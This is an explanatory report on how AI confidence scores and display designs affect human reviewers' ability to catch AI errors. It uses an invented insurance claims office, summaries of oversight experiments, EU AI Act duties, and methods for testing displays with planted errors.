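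The display changes her response bias from claim to claim but doesn't make her any better at reading invoices. Over all 1,000 claims, she may still separate right from wrong advice better than before, because the score carries information. But the score doesn't help her find the 40 errors among the 800 claims marked 95%, since it is the same for all of them. Even a careful reviewer who uses the display correctly will let some of these errors through because the evidence against them is too weak. If she also stops opening the files, she will miss even the errors for which the files contain strong evidence.

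The next table shows how this could affect the number of errors she catches. The catch rates are again invented.

| Errors | Caught without the display | Caught with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 60 marked 70% | 30 (50%) | 48 (80%) |
| 40 marked 95% | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
| All 100 | 50 | 56 |

With the display, she catches six more errors in total, but she misses 32 confident errors instead of 20. If she caught less than 5% of the confident errors, or fewer than two, she would catch fewer errors overall than without the display.

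Some errors may also do more harm than others. If missing a confident error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as missing an uncertain one, the display does net harm even at the catch rates in the table. At these rates, the display increases the number of errors caught only if fewer than half of all errors come with high confidence.

The results of Behzad and colleagues' income task support the direction of these changes, though not the exact numbers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that the benefits of confidence scores for oversight seem inconsistent, and differences in the mix of errors could be one reason.

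### A less accurate system can be easier to oversee

An office choosing between two systems should therefore compare both their accuracy and how well their confidence scores distinguish correct from incorrect advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls the latter metacognitive sensitivity and uses signal detection theory to derive how it affects the accuracy of people who receive the advice. Under some conditions, people do better with a less accurate AI whose confidence is more informative. The paper calls this an inversion scenario and also reports it in an experiment where people made perceptual judgements with an AI's help.

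Suppose one system is right on 900 of 1,000 claims and always displays 90% confidence. Another is right on only 880, but it displays 97.5% confidence on 800 claims, of which 780 are right, and 50% on the other 200, of which 100 are right. Reviewer B, who gets 80% of any group of claims right on her own, does best with the first system by following it every time, which gives 900 correct decisions. With the second, she can follow the confident advice and decide the other 200 claims herself, which gives 780 + 160 = 940. The second system makes only 20 errors at high confidence, which she misses by following its advice.

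### An experiment on confidence and human effort

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested whether people should see an AI's confidence and which cases people should decide. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, gave the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities before showing them to anyone.

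In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability, could search the web, and learned the right answer after each judgement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and could win a further prize for accurate probabilities.

The researchers estimated V(x), the share of statements that people classified correctly, for every displayed probability x. Anyone who followed the AI would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). A displayed 24%, for example, means the statement is 76% likely to be false. The table compares V(x) with max(x, 1 − x) at four values of x.

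| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who saw it were right | Following the AI would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People improved on the AI most when it was unsure. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate copying it. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving people's overall accuracy at 73.5%, compared with the AI's 73.3%.

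People thus gave confident predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements people rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, they estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. If that is right, a more persuasive display would not address the main problem.

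Professionals may differ, however. In an earlier study, Agarwal and others found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident, and suggested that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

People also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. This could be a sensible way to save time, but it could also make errors harder to catch.

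A second experiment measured the damage by having people judge some statements without seeing the AI's probability. When the AI was more than 75% sure that a statement was true, seeing the probability cut the time people spent by about 7 seconds but barely reduced the accuracy of their own information. When the AI was more than 75% sure that a statement was false, seeing the probability reduced the share of statements people would have judged correctly from their own information by 2.7 percentage points. Across all statements, the loss of accuracy was close to zero.

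Reduced effort can matter more in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues describe work by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise AI predictions reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and people made better decisions with a less precise AI. The fact-checkers learned the right answer after each statement, which may have kept them more alert than a reviewer who rarely gets feedback.

### Should software settle the confident cases?

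Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage results to predict how well other arrangements would work. They assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever rule produced it. For each possible rule, they could then take the expected accuracy from V(x) where people decided and from max(x, 1 − x) where the software decided alone.

The second experiment tested five arrangements. Each participant judged eight statements under each arrangement, 40 in all. The accuracies below include statements that the software settled by itself.

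| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software settles confident cases, people decide the rest | AI's probability | 74.9% |
| Software settles confident cases, people decide the rest | Only the average probability for the cases they receive | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |

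When people made every decision themselves, seeing the AI's probability clearly helped. But the probability conveyed both a prediction and a confidence level, so this comparison doesn't show what confidence adds when people can already see the AI's advice. Showing three levels worked about as well as showing the full range.

The AI's confidence was most useful for deciding which cases people should see. Accuracy was highest when the software settled the cases where the AI was confident and people judged the rest. Showing people the AI's probability on those remaining cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

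The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of all five results. Without the AI's probabilities, people did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. The assumption doesn't hold exactly, but it seems close enough for this task.

There are good reasons to automate the cases where the AI is confident. People made decisions in these cases less accurate, and their time was more useful elsewhere. Automating these cases and showing people the AI's probability on the rest reduced average human effort from about 45 seconds per statement to 20.

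The case for having people decide only the statements on which the model is uncertain may get stronger as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their 2024 data on human behaviour to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. They estimated an accuracy of 86.4% if the model decided every statement, 83.0% if people decided every statement after seeing the model's probabilities, and 86.7% if people decided only the 13.9% of statements on which the model was uncertain.

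These forecasts assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's. The model's true accuracy may also be higher than 86.4%, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

The policy also leaves many errors unreviewed. With GPT-4o, the software would decide 54.5% of the statements, and the published averages imply that it would get roughly one in seven of these wrong. In the invented insurance office, automating the 800 claims marked 95% would leave all 40 errors among them uncorrected. The reviewer would have caught eight of them. But if she also reversed 2% of the 760 correct recommendations, she would have made about 15 new mistakes, so the office would get about seven more claims right without her.

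Whether seven more correct claims are worth eight uncaught errors depends on the consequences of those errors. Agarwal and colleagues count every wrong classification equally in their main analysis, but a claims office might not, since wrongly refusing to repair someone's home is worse than overpaying for a carpet. Agarwal and colleagues also recognise that society may prefer people to make the final decision in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, particularly where these significantly affect their lives.

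The office would also have a harder time noticing when the policy stopped working. The method needs calibrated scores, and Agarwal and colleagues say that designers can recalibrate them as cases slowly change, but recalibrating requires knowing the right answers. If a new kind of fraud led the AI to make wrong recommendations with 95% confidence, no reviewer would see those claims, and the office might collect little of the evidence it needed to correct the scores.

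### Which cases reach the reviewer?

A milder policy than automation is to have a person review the uncertain cases first, or review only those. How well this works depends on how the office obtains the confidence score and where it sets the threshold. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how fragile this can be. She had GPT-4o assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that British MPs had asked the Prime Minister. She compared eight versions of the system that differed in details such as the prompt's instructions and examples. Their accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

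Yorke then applied the same hypothetical review rule to each version, flagging every answer with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version. The table compares the default version with one that asked the model to reason before answering. The last column, calculated from her figures, counts every disagreement with the human coders as an error.

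| Version | Answers flagged | Accuracy overall | Accuracy of unflagged answers | Errors that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% | About 65% |
| Reasoning first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% | About 2% |

A perfect reviewer could catch about two thirds of the default version's errors, but almost none of the errors from the version that reasoned first. An organisation using either version could truthfully say that a person reviewed every uncertain answer.

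This doesn't show that reasoning makes language models overconfident. Yorke took the score from the probability of a topic code at one point in the output. When the reasoning came first, that point could come before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer. But an office could easily make the same mistake without noticing, because overall accuracy would look normal.

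Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, Yorke also did not calibrate the scores. Calibration would give a 90% threshold the same meaning in every version, but it couldn't make an uninformative score useful.

Sending a case to a reviewer only when several versions disagree would miss errors that all the versions share. On 191 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, all eight versions gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Some of those human labels may be wrong, since a question can fit more than one topic. But all eight versions used the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

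### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in recruitment and credit scoring. The insurer's flood-claims system would probably not qualify, because the only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that Articles 9 to 15 apply mainly to providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into service. Organisations that use the system are called deployers.

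| Article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its expected accuracy, the metrics used and known circumstances that could affect it. |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. |
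| 15 | Achieve an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, and declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. |

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

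None of the three articles expressly requires a confidence score for individual outputs. Articles 13 and 15 require accuracy information about the system as a whole, so the insurer's provider, if the Act covered it, could declare an accuracy of 90% without mentioning that some recommendations are right 95% of the time and others only 70%. A confidence display could help the provider meet Article 14's requirement on interpreting output, provided that users understand the score. But it could also worsen automation bias when the displayed confidence is high, and Article 14 is also meant to help overseers guard against that bias. The article requires at least that overseers be aware of the bias, but a reviewer can be aware of it and still not open the file.

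Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they often call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to the organisations involved. That is reasonable, because a recruiter and a border agency need different tests, but it means the law doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* notes that current legislation doesn't define criteria for adequate supervision or specify which skills overseers need.

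### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Ben Green (2022) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that oversight policies often assume abilities that reviewers may not have. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) cites Green and several others for evidence that people in many settings can't accurately judge an algorithm's quality and are poor at deciding whether to correct it. Walter concludes that policymakers should rely on human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

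*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform their experts, yet then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes. The paper also cites cases in which human operators did identify a system's errors.

In the fact-checking experiment, people did worse than the AI on statements where it was confident, but they were right 62% of the time when its displayed confidence was 50%. This suggests that the objection is strongest against rules that rely on human review to improve confident cases, and weaker against rules that send people the uncertain ones. The participants were untrained members of the public, though, and specialists with access to other information might do better on both kinds of case.

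Gaube and colleagues do not deny that oversight often fails. In their framework, published in March 2026, they treat the abilities that Green questioned as conditions that an organisation has to check. Overseers can monitor successfully only if the right information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and enough time and resources to carry out the action.

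A confidence display mainly helps with the first condition, and only if the scores are valid. It could draw the reviewer's attention to claims marked 70%, but it doesn't help her notice a forged invoice in a claim marked 95%. It also doesn't help a reviewer whose manager sets a target of 60 claims an hour. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

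They also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system do better together than either would alone. Displayed confidence seems best suited to handover, because a low score can indicate that the system has reached its limits. Error detection is harder because it includes catching errors that the system gives no sign of.

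Other people can help the reviewer find those errors. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. One person may correct individual outputs in real time, while others look for patterns across many cases and change the system, or check that the organisation is following the rules. A reviewer who sees one confident refusal has little reason to question it, but a colleague who studies six months of appeals might notice that customers win most of those about burst pipes, and could have the system retrained. This wouldn't help the first customers, but it might be the only realistic way to find errors that look convincing individually.

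The framework addresses badly designed oversight better than it addresses Green's doubts about human ability. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. But they didn't measure whether overseers who used the template caught more errors, so the template sets out what an organisation would have to demonstrate but doesn't show that people can meet those conditions. They accept that some oversight may be impossible, and that an organisation can end up with a scapegoat who is held responsible but lacks the power to prevent harm.

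Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that oversight needs. Gaube and colleagues list reduced practice and missing feedback among the causes. If the insurer's software settled the 800 claims it was confident about by itself, the reviewer would practise only on the other 200. She would get more experience with difficult claims but see few ordinary ones, and might become worse at spotting unusual claims that look routine.

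## How can a confidence display be designed and tested for human control?

An office that wants its reviewers to catch errors has to decide what the confidence display looks like, but also when reviewers see the advice, whether they have to ask for it, what they learn about similar claims, and which claims they review.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If the reviewer has to decide a claim before she sees the recommendation, she can't approve the recommendation without some thought of her own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, habitual judgement so that people think a decision through. Doctors and pilots use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

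Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. In the three forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. In the comparison designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately, and some versions also showed a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure.

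| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people follow wrong advice less often, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, and accuracy on those meals, calculated from the averages, fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

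The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. The confidence percentage also made no significant difference when the advice appeared immediately.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust in the system and less desire to use it, but these differences were not significant. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more than others on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. On the easier step of spotting the right ingredient, both groups improved when the AI was wrong.

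Having people answer before they see the AI's advice can fail because they stick to their first answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed 10 existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgement only 34% of the time, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the contradicting advice was wrong. An office that cares mostly about catching the AI's errors might accept that people reject most of the correct advice that contradicts them, though each first answer also takes extra time.

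### Asking for the advice, or waiting for it

A display can hide the advice behind a button, so that reviewers only have to click when they want help. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gives a reason to let people choose when to see a second opinion. People tend to rely on an AI more when it is right than when it is wrong, so they may have some sense of when they need a second opinion.

That sense is least useful when the reviewer feels sure but is wrong. In the event-planning study by Colombatto and colleagues, less self-confident people were more likely to ask for advice. If the reviewer sees the recommendation at once but has to click for its confidence score, she will probably click on claims she already doubts. She would then miss the more useful warning, a low score on a claim that looks obvious. Buçinca and colleagues' button revealed the advice and explanation together, so their experiment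 doesn't test a button for confidence alone.

Asking for advice doesn't necessarily make people more careful with it either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people and deliberately wrong AI advice. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people requested it or it appeared automatically. Paying people for accuracy made them override the advice more often, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people without AI. This matters in a claims office, where a reviewer who admits she doesn't know can pass the file to a colleague.

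Delaying the advice fails if people don't wait for it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants handled simulated medical emergencies, and one version of the system showed its recommendation only at the end of a voiceover. Participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions where it was correct and 31 of the 102 where it was incorrect.

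Showing people AI advice less often may also make them rely on it more when they do see it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier evidence of this "scarcity effect".

### Showing the record for similar cases

A display can show how often the system was right on claims like the current one. In the income task by Behzad and colleagues, this helped about as much as a confidence score. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested a related display on 50 people who judged whether moles were cancerous. Each person answered first, then saw an AI's answer either alone or with a raw confidence percentage, a calibrated percentage or a count. In one count, the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and be correct on 51 of those 72.

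Only people who saw counts switched to the AI's answer more readily when its confidence was higher. But they were no better at rejecting its wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and contradicted their first answer, they switched in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for people who saw no confidence. These numbers are too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the main analysis seems to treat repeated decisions by one person as independent, which would overstate the evidence for counts.

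The counts are also questionable because Cao and colleagues calculated the 51 as 72% of 72 instead of counting past results. If "similar images" means images with the same calibrated confidence of 72%, the AI would call all 100 benign and be right about 72. A count from real files would avoid this problem, but the office would need to know the outcomes of enough similar claims, and the reviewer would need time to read the result.

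An AI's good record on similar cases can still mislead people about a particular case. The AI made its most confident error when it called a cancer benign with a raw confidence of 94%. Before seeing its answer, 86% of participants had correctly said the image showed cancer. An excellent record on similar images would have given them a reason to change their minds.

### Who sets the threshold for review?

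Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, calculated what would have happened in an experiment with visual puzzles if software had decided the cases where the AI was confident. Their rule used the AI's answer if the AI's two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of AI errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. They applied the rule after the experiment, so these results show what a threshold can do under favourable conditions.

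None of the experiments covered here compares thresholds set by developers, managers and reviewers. Developers know how the scores behave and may notice when an update changes them, as prompt changes did in Yorke's test. Managers know the consequences of a wrong refusal, but they want short queues. Reviewers know which claims need a second look, but a reviewer with a target of 60 claims an hour has a reason to set the threshold too low.

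It might make sense for managers to set the threshold based on the cost of errors, for developers to recheck it after each update, and for reviewers to add claims to the queue whenever they see a reason to. The office should also send reviewers a random sample of claims above the threshold to detect whether the high-confidence recommendations are getting worse.

Disagreement between a person and an AI can replace the threshold. Berger and colleagues propose that the two judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the advice breaks the tie. Suppose the insurer's reviewers are each right on 80% of claims, the system is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The office would then get 928 of 1,000 claims right and need a second reviewer for 260.

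Across the 10 datasets, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The researchers calculated this by combining decisions people had made without AI, so nobody has shown that the method works as well in a real office. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come from the additional person, so a fairer comparison would give the advised reviewer a colleague too.

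The method is also worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, because people often make the same mistakes as the AI. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the reviewer and the system make the same mistake on a claim, nobody checks the claim again.

### The best support depends on the task

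Cohen and colleagues also compared kinds of support on two tasks. In one, 100 people chose the missing panel in a visual pattern. In the other, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions each person saw. The table shows the LSAT results.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Right advice followed | AI errors corrected |
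|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both follow right advice and correct wrong advice. But on the visual puzzles, no form of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors on these puzzles with a language model's explanation and 37.5% with probabilities, though the differences in correction rates narrowly missed significance.

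A written argument about a logic question is plausibly easier to check than a written description of a pattern. But the LSAT explanations came from ChatGPT-5 and the puzzle explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, so their quality may have differed as well. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences on the puzzles. Insurance reviewers do both kinds of task when they read policy wording and look at photographs of damage, and they may need different support for each.

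### A test with planted errors

The office can test a display by slipping old claims with known outcomes into a set of cases for review. It should assign reviewers at random to three groups:

- The first sees the recommendation without confidence.
- The second also sees the confidence score.
- The third sees the score and the reason for it, such as "Payment was correct for 19 of the 20 most similar claims."

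Every reviewer sees the recommendation and can reverse it, so the groups differ only in what they learn about the system's confidence.

The set should include errors at both high and low confidence, at the rates the scores imply. If half of the recommendations marked 95% were wrong, reviewers would learn to ignore the score, and the test would no longer be of a calibrated display. The insurer's display stays exactly calibrated if the set has 60 claims marked 95% and 10 marked 70%, with three errors in each group. Different reviewers should get different errors, drawn from a large pool, because otherwise the result may depend on a few unusually convincing invoices.

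| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Errors reversed, at each confidence level | It rises if reviewers reverse everything |
| False alarms | Correct recommendations reversed, at each level | There are none if reviewers accept everything |
| Time | Seconds per claim, and whether the reviewer opened the file | A confusing display also takes longer |
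| Overrides | All reversals, and whether the new decision was right | The total mixes catches with false alarms |
| Perceived performance | The reviewer's estimate of the system's accuracy | It can be right while she misses every error |
| Sense of agency | Questionnaire answers | It can rise without any change in decisions |

The office should also record whether an override leads to the right decision. In the meal experiment, when the AI's advice was wrong, participants rejected it but still gave a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

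*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares ways to present AI advice and illustrates why catch rate and false alarms have to be kept separate. Across its four conditions, for each percentage point increase in the share of right advice people followed, the share of wrong advice they rejected fell by 0.88 points.

Tests should also measure how confident users feel, separately from how accurate they are. In another puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered alone, saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

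In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) offer a 22-item questionnaire on the sense of agency, covering influence, ownership and responsibility. Its items cover, for example, whether people found the advice easy to ignore and would defend their decisions to an outside reviewer. Nobody has validated it yet, and its developers warn that answering it repeatedly may change people's sense of agency. The office should therefore use it once, at the end. Asking about trust during the task may do less harm. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported their trust made final decisions about as accurately as people who did not (61.9% and 60.2%), and the two groups relied on the advice to a similar degree.

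### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers without a confidence display catch 50% of confident errors, and the office wants to know if the display reduces this to 35%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false positive. If every response is independent, the number of planted errors needed in each group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

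Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.35. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167. A slightly more precise version of the formula gives 170. Detecting a smaller fall, from 50% to 45%, would require about 1,565.

Responses from one reviewer are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to catch more errors than a careless one. The usual correction multiplies the number of errors needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each reviewer sees and ρ is how strongly one reviewer's responses resemble each other. If each reviewer sees three confident errors and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 1.4, and the office needs 238 errors in each group, or 80 reviewers. If each reviewer saw six confident errors, 57 reviewers per group would be enough, but each would have to check 140 claims to keep the display calibrated.

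Few insurers can spare 240 reviewers. A smaller office could have each reviewer use all three displays in random order. This keeps differences between reviewers from affecting the comparison, but reviewers may carry habits from one display to the next. The office could also pool its test with other offices. Finding no significant fall in a small test wouldn't show that the display is safe.

### What influence adds to agreement

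Many evaluations report how often people's final decisions match the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that high agreement with an accurate system may only be compliance. Some agreement also involves no reliance, as noted earlier.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose measures that compare people's decisions before and after they see the advice. Their Influence Index is the increase in agreement with the AI, adjusted for chance. If the reviewer agrees with the system on 74% of claims before seeing its advice and 86% afterwards, and chance would produce 50%, her adjusted agreement rises from 0.48 to 0.72, so the index is 0.24. Reporting only the 86% would not show that most of this agreement existed before she saw the advice.

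The paper applies the measures to four studies of medical diagnosis. Final agreement was 71% for knee scans and 72% for spinal X-rays, but the index was about zero for the scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The radiologists reading the scans changed their answers only 6% of the time, and often kept wrong answers despite correct advice. These figures are uncertain because the X-ray study had only seven doctors and 12 images, and the index for the scans was positive in every subgroup the paper reports, which is hard to reconcile with an overall value of about zero.

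Following wrong advice also raises the index, so it can't show whether the influence was good. A second measure, appropriate influence, compares how often people rely on the AI appropriately with how often they would do so if their decisions and the AI's were unrelated. It was 0.04 for heart traces and −0.59 for knee scans. The knee score is negative partly because, as in the study of logic puzzles, agreeing with right advice from the start counts as appropriate reliance only if the person becomes more confident. A radiologist who already gave the top confidence rating of six can't do that.

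Both measures need a first answer from each reviewer, and asking for one is a forcing design. An office that doesn't plan to use that design should collect first answers from a separate group, so that its main test reflects how reviewers will work.

### Months of use, rare errors and late feedback

A display that passes the test may still fail later. Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that their studies cover a single period and can't show how reliance changes with experience. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that longer exposure to advice may change people's confidence more than a short experiment does, but didn't test this.

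Errors will often be rarer at work than in the test, where reviewers see six errors in 70 claims. If a more accurate system is right on 99.5% of its confident recommendations, and a reviewer handles 200 of those a week, she will see about one confident error a week. Accepting these recommendations without opening the files would save her hours and almost never seem to cause a problem. Because outcomes arrive late or never, she would rarely find out about the errors she missed.

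The office can keep testing by planting errors in live work, with a safeguard that stops payment on the planted claims. With one planted error per reviewer per week, an office with 30 reviewers would collect 180 responses in six weeks, before correcting for repeated responses from the same reviewer. The office could tell reviewers immediately which planted errors they had missed, and compare catch rates after one month, six months and a year. But one planted error a week would double the number of confident errors each reviewer sees, and knowing about the planted claims might keep reviewers more alert. The measured catch rate would then be higher than in an office that had stopped planting errors.
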